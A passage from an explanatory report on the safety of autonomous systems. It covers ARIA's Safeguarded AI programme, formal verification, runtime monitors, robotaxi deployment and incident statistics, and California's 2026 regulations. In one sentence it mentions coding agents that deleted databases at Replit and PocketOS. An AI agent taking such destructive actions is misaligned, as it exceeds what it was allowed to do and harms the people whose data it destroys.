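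The proposal also includes a monitor that compares observations with the world model while the system runs. If they disagree, the monitor hands control to a backup that makes weaker assumptions. A commenter on *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* objects that a real guarantee would make monitoring pointless. That would be true of an unconditional guarantee, but this one depends on the model, so the model is worth checking. The harder problem is that a monitor can miss effects for which the model has no variable, such as the dirt on the rug, and that the backup's own model can be wrong, as Cruise's was.

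Developers can also restrict a proof to a bounded setting or a limited time, after which the system must pass verification again or shut down. A shorter time reduces $n$ and makes the proof easier. Software is the most favourable setting because people wrote the rules of the programming language and can state them exactly. But Dalrymple and colleagues note that attackers have broken even formally verified systems by exploiting physical properties of the hardware.

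### The Safeguarded AI programme

The UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) is putting £59 million into a programme based on these ideas. Dalrymple was the programme's first director. Its aim in 2024 was to show that AI could do useful work in safety-critical industries under mathematical guarantees, using a "gatekeeper" that would check an AI's outputs before they took effect. The University of Oxford's *Oxford researchers awarded ARIA funding to develop safety-first AI* (2025) reports that nine teams received funding to develop methods for the applications track.

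*AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (November 2025) explained why ARIA had cancelled the programme's £18 million machine-learning track. Dalrymple said general AI models had improved faster than he expected and would probably gain many of the necessary abilities anyway. ARIA later dropped the planned second phase of work on physical systems but let existing projects finish.

Nora Ammann has since succeeded Dalrymple as director, and he is now a technical adviser. In the revised plan of May 2026, *Safeguarded AI*, Ammann writes that timely international agreement on gatekeepers has become less likely. The programme, which ends in late 2027, now concentrates on open-source tools for proofs and on cybersecurity. By December 2026 it was funding eight cybersecurity projects with £22 million, according to ARIA's *Safeguarded AI*. Their targets include code on Android devices and software that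 contains AI agents.

The working demonstrations so far are in software, and the best known predate the programme. In *From Patching Bugs to Proving Them Gone*, Ammann describes a US military research programme that ran from 2012 to 2017 and produced flight-control software for a manned helicopter. Expert attackers could not break the software. She also reports that verifying seL4, the core of an operating system, took about 27 person-years for 9,300 lines of code.

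AI may reduce the effort needed to prove that software is correct. In 2026, a team used a general-purpose AI to translate the compression library zlib into Lean, a language for writing proofs that a computer can check. They proved that decompressing a compressed file always returns the original. On a 2025 benchmark, existing models produced verified code for 82 percent of tasks in one proof language but 27 percent in another.

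These results support the verifier part of the proposal, but they do not test whether anyone can build an adequate world model of a street or a home. ARIA's supply-chain team has interviewed more than 80 people in the drug industry and built mathematical models of their work, but ARIA has not reported a deployed physical system with the kind of guarantee the 2024 paper describes. Ammann acknowledges that a proof is only as strong as its specification and assumptions, and that getting these right for a real system remains hard. ARIA's autumn call for cybersecurity projects, in *Safeguarded AI*, asks for proofs under clearly stated assumptions and has a separate team attack each verified system.

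### Where judgement remains

The flood in San Antonio shows how the two approaches differ. Suppose nobody has listed floods as a hazard, and a car meets one deep enough to carry it away once in ten million miles. A fleet that drives 20 million test miles has an 86 percent chance of meeting at least one. A proof that assumes some grip on the road does not cover the flood, however many miles the fleet drives. But the proof does cover a pedestrian who steps out in a way that no test has included, as long as she moves no faster than it assumes.

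A company can use test miles to claim that harm from all causes is below a certain rate for the system and conditions it tested, but its engineers must judge whether an updated system or a new city is similar enough for those miles to count. If the company has a proof, it can claim that the system meets its specification in every case the model allows, however rare. Engineers must then judge whether the model allows enough cases and whether the specification describes the harm people care about. No calculation can determine how much risk the public should accept, but both approaches can make the chosen figure open to challenge.

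Developers can use driving data to check the assumptions of a safety proof. Suppose a car's braking proof assumes that pedestrians never enter the lane faster than 2 m/s, but on real roads one does so about every 100,000 miles. A fleet driving two million miles a week would record about 20 violations in a week, probably without an injury, whereas gathering enough evidence from deaths would take years. Engineers could then raise the assumed speed and accept a slower car. This works only for quantities that the car measures and that developers have chosen to compare with the model.

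## Why the problem matters more as deployment grows

A gap in a model can go unnoticed for years if the system seldom encounters the situation that exposes it. As more people use the system, it encounters that situation sooner, and any resulting harm recurs more often before engineers can fix the cause.

### How far deployment has gone

Waymo grew from 50,000 paid rides a week in May 2024 to 500,000 in March 2026, according to a company post cited in Liberal.gr's *Waymo*. By September it was operating in 13 metropolitan areas. *4 Millionen Fahrten pro Monat?* (Herger, 2026) relays Bloomberg's estimates of more than 1,200 Waymo cars in San Francisco, more than 900 in Los Angeles and only dozens in Denver.

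Mileage has grown even faster than the area served. Waymo drove 33.3 million miles in California in the third quarter of 2026, according to state data in Hubbard's *Waymo's California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up* (2026). That is more than half the 61.5 million miles that the California State Assembly's *Overview of the Department of Motor Vehicle's April 2026 Autonomous Vehicle Regulations* (2026) gives for the whole period from 2023 to the third quarter of 2025.

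In China, the technology company Baidu runs a robotaxi service called Apollo Go. Baidu (2026) reports that the service completed 3.2 million fully driverless rides in the first quarter of 2026, or about 250,000 a week. In November, Baidu told investors that the service's cars drove about 34 million autonomous kilometres worldwide in the third quarter. That is 21 million miles, less than Waymo drove in California alone.

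These services are still small. Uber completed about 13.5 billion trips in 2025, or some 260 million a week, roughly 500 times Waymo's number.

Warehouse robots are more numerous, although they work in buildings that their owners control. Amazon announced in 2025 that it had deployed its millionth.

The best available measure of the deployment of software agents is McKinsey's survey of 1,719 people in May and June, *The state of AI in 2026* (Tinkoff, Van der Veken and colleagues, 2026). Among respondents from organisations with annual revenue above $1 billion, 40 percent said their organisation was scaling AI agents in at least one part of the business, up from 27 percent a year earlier. At smaller organisations the share stayed at about 22 percent. Of the large organisations, 31 percent were scaling coding agents, the kind that deleted the databases at Replit and PocketOS. The survey does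 not measure how many commands the agents issue or what they have permission to change, which matters more for safety.

### Rare events become regular

Suppose a harmful event has probability $p$ on each trip and a company provides $N$ trips a week. The expected number of events in a week is $Np$, and the chance of at least one is

$$1-(1-p)^N\approx 1-e^{-Np}$$

At half a million trips a week, an event that occurs on one trip in a million happens about once every two weeks on average. The chance of at least one in any given week is 39 percent.

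| Trips a week | One-in-a-million event | One-in-100-million event |
|---|---|---|
| 50,000 (Waymo, May 2024) | Every 20 weeks | Every 38 years |
| 500,000 (Waymo, March 2026) | Every 2 weeks | Every 4 years |
| 260 million (Uber's average, 2025) | 37 a day | 2 or 3 a week |

The risk to a single passenger is the same in every row. A larger fleet reveals the hazard sooner, after about the same number of trips, but it keeps driving while engineers find the cause and replace the software. Waymo took eight weeks from the first known school bus violation to finish its update. In eight weeks, an event that occurs once per million trips on average would happen an average of 0.4 times at the 2024 volume and four times at the 2026 volume. With ten times as many trips, Waymo would have to finish the update in less than six days to keep the number of repeats the same.

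Such events can be obscure. In October 2021, a test car belonging to Pony.ai, another robotaxi company, hit a road divider and a traffic sign in California. NHTSA found that the driving software had shut down less than 2.5 seconds earlier because a diagnostic check could mistake a harmless rounding discrepancy for an error in the car's location. That recall covered three vehicles, while each of Waymo's two recalls in November 2026 covered 4,488. If each car drove the same amount, a fault that struck a fleet of three once in ten years would strike a fleet of 4,488 about every two and a half days.

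Growth also increases the demand for human help. In the third quarter of 2026, Waymo's remote staff assisted stopped cars in California 161,824 times, or about 1,760 times a day. Hubbard calculates a rate of 4.9 stops per 1,000 miles, the same as in the previous quarter, so additional experience did not noticeably reduce the software's need for help. Some of these stops may be precautionary, so the rate is only a rough measure of how often the cars' models are inadequate.

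### The same mistake in every car

Cars that run the same software can all make the same mistake, whereas human drivers make different mistakes at different times. If ten human drivers reach a badly marked road closure in one evening, and each has an independent 1 percent chance of entering it, the expected number who enter is 0.1, and the chance that five or more do is about 1 in 40 million. If all ten cars instead run the same software, which misreads one closure in a hundred, the expected number is still 0.1, but there is a 1 percent chance that all ten enter.

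Real cars approach from different angles and in different traffic, so they do not all fail at the same time. Even so, seven Waymo cars entered Bay Area construction zones on a single day in May 2026. Ten failures can also do more damage together than separately. For example, an ambulance can usually get around one stalled car, but perhaps not a street full of them.

Shared software also makes errors easier to fix. Waymo can correct an error in thousands of cars with one update, but there is no comparable way to correct every human driver who misreads road cones. The benefit depends on how quickly the company notices the error and whether the update works.

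Software agents are a less clear case. Many companies use the same few language models, so a mistaken assumption that a model learned in training could recur at every company that uses that model. The consequences would vary, because one company may give its agent a token that can delete storage volumes and another may not.

### Places and people the designers did not study

*Challenges and Directions in Avoiding Negative Side Effects* (Saisubramanian, 2021) lists cultural differences between a product's developers and its users among the causes of incomplete models. The vacuum cleaners that mistook hair for dust had this problem once they went on sale in Asia. Robotaxis are now expanding quickly into new places. Baidu and Uber reported that Apollo Go's network covered 22 cities in February 2026, and by October it covered 30. In London, where people drive on the left, Baidu is still testing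 with safety operators on board.

Waymo added nearly 250 square miles of robotaxi coverage across five areas within a week in October (Lambert, 2026, *Waymo adds nearly 250 square miles of robotaxi coverage in 5 cities*). The area covered by its reports to California's regulator grew from 1,796 census tracts in five counties to 6,298 tracts in 18 counties. This is the territory where Waymo has permission to expand, and Hubbard cautions that the data do not show where rides took place.

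When a company expands into a new area, it cannot tell from its record in the old one which local habits, signs or weather its model lacks. This is true even when the new area is no harder to drive in, such as a suburb with wider roads and fewer pedestrians than central San Francisco. California has also opened its roads to driverless heavy trucks. Their makers must first test for 500,000 miles with a driver, but only 100,000 of those miles have to be in the state.

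### What incident counts show

A count of reported incidents depends on three quantities:

$$C=E\times r\times q$$

The number of reported incidents is $E \times r \times q$, where $E$ is the amount of use, $r$ is the number of incidents per unit of use, and $q$ is the share of incidents that somebody reports. If use doubles and journalists become twice as likely to cover a failure, this number quadruples even though the system is as safe as before.

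Stanford University's AI Index counted 233 incidents from the AI Incident Database for 2024, 56 percent more than for 2023. Most of the entries come from news coverage, and nobody has a comparable measure of how much people used AI in those years, so the increase doesn't measure a change in risk. Incident collections are more useful for identifying what kinds of things go wrong. Oregon State University's *Negative Side Effects*, the repository that Saisubramanian and colleagues set up, records the setting, place and date of each incident.

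Robotaxi data are better because companies must report crashes to NHTSA. The California State Assembly paper, written for a hearing in June 2026, reports 927 crashes in the previous 12 months. Since 2021, it reports 218 crashes with injuries, of which 183 were minor and seven serious, and two deaths. These figures do not show who was at fault. Of the crashes reported to California's DMV between 2018 and 2022, 58 percent were rear-end collisions. The driver behind may have been careless, or the automated car may have braked for no good reason. Cruise had to recall its software because of unnecessary hard braking after an earlier NHTSA investigation.

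California also collects mileage, so collision rates can be calculated. Waymo's reported collisions there fell from 291 in the second quarter of 2026 to 201 in the third while its mileage rose 18 percent, so the rate fell from about 10.3 to 6.0 per million miles. A drop this large is very unlikely to be chance, but it doesn't prove that the software improved by 40 percent. The count includes any contact, however minor, and the mix of roads changed as the service area grew and freeway rides returned.

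For more serious crashes, Baidu reports that its driverless cars averaged one airbag deployment per 14.4 million kilometres up to the end of June. To judge that figure, one would need the rate for human drivers on the same streets.

Reporting is especially patchy for failures that cause no crash. In a 2023 letter, San Francisco's transportation authority described robotaxis blocking lanes for minutes to hours. It thought the known cases were a fraction of the total, because most reported incidents happened late at night, when few people were around to notice, and because many witnesses would not think to call 911. The DMV learned of stalled cars only from social media and the news. Its new rules require companies to report them, so the official count will rise from zero once reporting begins.

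### Who bears the harm

Unlike a robotaxi's passengers, the pedestrian in Tempe, the children getting off a school bus and the road workers behind the cones did not choose to rely on an autonomous car. The stalled cars described in the San Francisco letter were concentrated downtown, at intersections, and on streets with bus services, cycle routes or a bad record of serious crashes, so they delayed and endangered people who may never take a robotaxi.

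Empty cars shift the balance of risk further toward people outside the car, because they have no passengers to injure but can still hit a cyclist. In the third quarter of 2026, Waymo's cars in California had no rider aboard for 47.9 percent of their miles, up from 41.1 percent the quarter before.

Many people also expect the economic effects to be uneven. UC San Diego's *Americans Don't Just Fear Driverless Cars Will Crash* reports that more than 60 percent of respondents in a US survey would probably or definitely avoid riding in a driverless car. About 85 percent expected the technology to cost jobs in ride-hailing and delivery. More than 46 percent expected it to widen the income gap, while about 6 percent expected it to narrow the gap. The survey did not measure actual economic effects, but it shows that many people think others will receive the benefits.

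People who do use such systems seem to be fairly forgiving. Saisubramanian, Roberts and Zilberstein recruited 500 people through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website that pays people for small online tasks, and invited 300 of them to complete two surveys. One was about a robot cleaner that sprays water on the wall while cleaning the floor, and the other was about a self-driving car that drives fast over potholes or brakes harshly at stop signs. Each survey received 183 valid responses.

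Respondents' tolerance of side effects depended on severity, and they would accept mild to moderate ones but wanted the system to minimize them. They were also willing to help by giving feedback, marking safe areas or rearranging the surroundings, and were generally willing to let the system do its task less efficiently. They accepted lower efficiency more readily from the car, which Saisubramanian attributes to human drivers also taking longer routes to avoid bumpy roads. One of the answers offered on trust was that it would fall if the system did not adapt over time.

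The survey results support the slack used in the box-pushing study, since users appear willing to give up some speed for fewer side effects. But the side effects in the survey mostly affected the users or their homes. A passenger who tolerates harsh braking cannot accept the risk on behalf of the driver behind. The respondents were also judging descriptions, and people who live with a side effect, such as a wall that is wet every morning, may be less patient.

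### Research money and new rules

Funders began to support work on unforeseen conditions before robotaxis became common. In 2019 DARPA, the US military's research agency, launched a programme on "open-world novelty" to develop AI systems that act appropriately when their designers' assumptions fail. The US National Science Foundation (NSF) followed in 2023 with Safe Learning-Enabled Systems, a $20 million programme funded jointly with Open Philanthropy. ARIA's £59 million programme on mathematical guarantees is larger than the NSF programme and most academic projects in the field.

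UN Regulation No. 157, which took effect in 2021 and covers automated lane-keeping, prohibits the system from causing collisions that are reasonably foreseeable and preventable. This gives manufacturers a reason to search for hazards, but it leaves open what should happen when a car meets one that nobody could reasonably have foreseen.

California's rules of April 28, 2026, rely more on limiting the damage afterwards. California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026) sets out requirements that correspond closely to earlier failures:

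- Companies must answer calls from first responders within 30 seconds. During the 2025 blackout, one responder had spent nearly an hour on hold with Waymo.
- Local emergency officials can declare a zone off limits, and companies must direct their cars to leave it within two minutes.
- The DMV can restrict a company's fleet size, locations, speeds or operation in certain weather. Previously it could only suspend or revoke a permit, and it had to negotiate a voluntary 50 percent cut in Cruise's fleet in August 2023.
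- Police can issue a notice to the manufacturer when a driverless car breaks a traffic law.

The emergency zones work only if the message reaches the cars and the cars can still move. If the mobile network fails, or stalled cars already block the exits, an order to leave within two minutes will achieve little. The reporting rules may help expose this weakness, because a company must state whether several of its cars became stuck at the same time.

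Koopman doubts that the size of a traffic fine matters much to a large company. In ABC7 News' *Driverless cars can now get citations*, he sees some validity in the argument that keeping a record of citations is enough, but says the consequences are what count. The DMV can add consequences by restricting operations. In November 2026 it barred Waymo's driverless cars from California's freeways, which was separate from Waymo's own freeway pauses that spring.

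Before a company can deploy ordinary self-driving cars commercially, it must complete 50,000 test miles with a driver and another 50,000 without one, and prepare a safety case. Fifty thousand miles is about four years of driving for one person. If a given type of failure never occurs over that distance, the rule of three implies only that it happens less often than about once every 17,000 miles. Testing can reveal that a car is plainly unready, but assurance about rarer hazards must come from the safety case and from monitoring after release.

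### The cost of waiting

Stricter rules can also lead to more deaths. In the RAND report *The Enemy of Good* (2017), Nidhi Kalra and David Groves compared allowing automated cars on the road once they were 10 percent safer than the average human driver with waiting until they were 75 or 90 percent safer. They modeled 500 possible futures, with different assumptions about how fast the technology would spread and improve. Early introduction saved more lives in nearly all of them, and over several decades the difference could reach hundreds of thousands.

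Keeping automated cars off the road until they are much safer than human drivers could lead to more deaths, as a simplified calculation shows. At the 2013 level of 32,719 American road deaths a year, automated cars that did a tenth of all driving and were 10 percent safer than human drivers would prevent about 330 deaths a year. If they improved steadily to 90 percent safer over ten years, they would prevent about 16,000 deaths in that decade. A country that waited until they were 90 percent safer would prevent none of those deaths, even if the cars improved just as fast without experience on the road.

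The conclusion depends on the early cars really being safer, which is very hard to prove if the improvement is small. A fleet that was truly 10 percent safer would need to drive more than 20 billion miles to have a 50 percent chance of showing, from deaths alone, that it was safer. Waymo's Californian fleet would take about 150 years to drive that far at its pace in the third quarter of 2026. Regulators would have to rely on injuries, minor crashes and simulation instead, and these may miss the rare conditions in which the cars are most dangerous.

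The calculation also assumes that each automated mile replaces a human one. With 47.9 percent of its miles empty, a robotaxi drives about 1.9 miles for every mile it carries a passenger. If its passengers would otherwise have driven themselves, a robotaxi that crashed 10 percent less often per mile would cause about 70 percent more crashes in total. It would have to crash about 48 percent less often per mile to keep the total the same. The difference would be smaller if the passengers would otherwise have taken a taxi, since taxis also drive empty between fares. Waymo's claimed reduction of 92 to 95 percent in serious-injury crashes would leave a large benefit in either case.

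A loss of public trust can also reverse the result. In the simplified calculation, cars that are 10 percent safer save about 330 lives a year, and cars that are 90 percent safer save about 2,900. If the reaction to an early crash delayed the better cars by one year, it would cancel about nine years of the early benefit. Such reactions do happen. Cruise lost its driverless permits because of one crash and the way it reported that crash. No one knows how often such reactions would delay the whole industry, though Waymo kept expanding after Cruise closed.

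An average improvement can still leave some people worse off. Suppose human drivers on a city's roads would kill 80 vehicle occupants and 20 pedestrians, while automated cars would kill 40 occupants and 30 pedestrians. Total deaths would fall by 30 percent, but pedestrian deaths would rise by half. Someone who counts only the total would approve the cars. Pedestrians could fairly object that they would face more risk so that other people can travel more safely.

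This objection supports separate limits for the people most exposed, and restrictions on the roads or conditions where the cars do worse than human drivers. It does not justify waiting for near-perfect cars everywhere, because the 40 occupants would die during the delay. Restrictions can also push trips onto other streets and cause crashes there, so regulators need crash rates for both places before they can tell whether a restriction saves lives.
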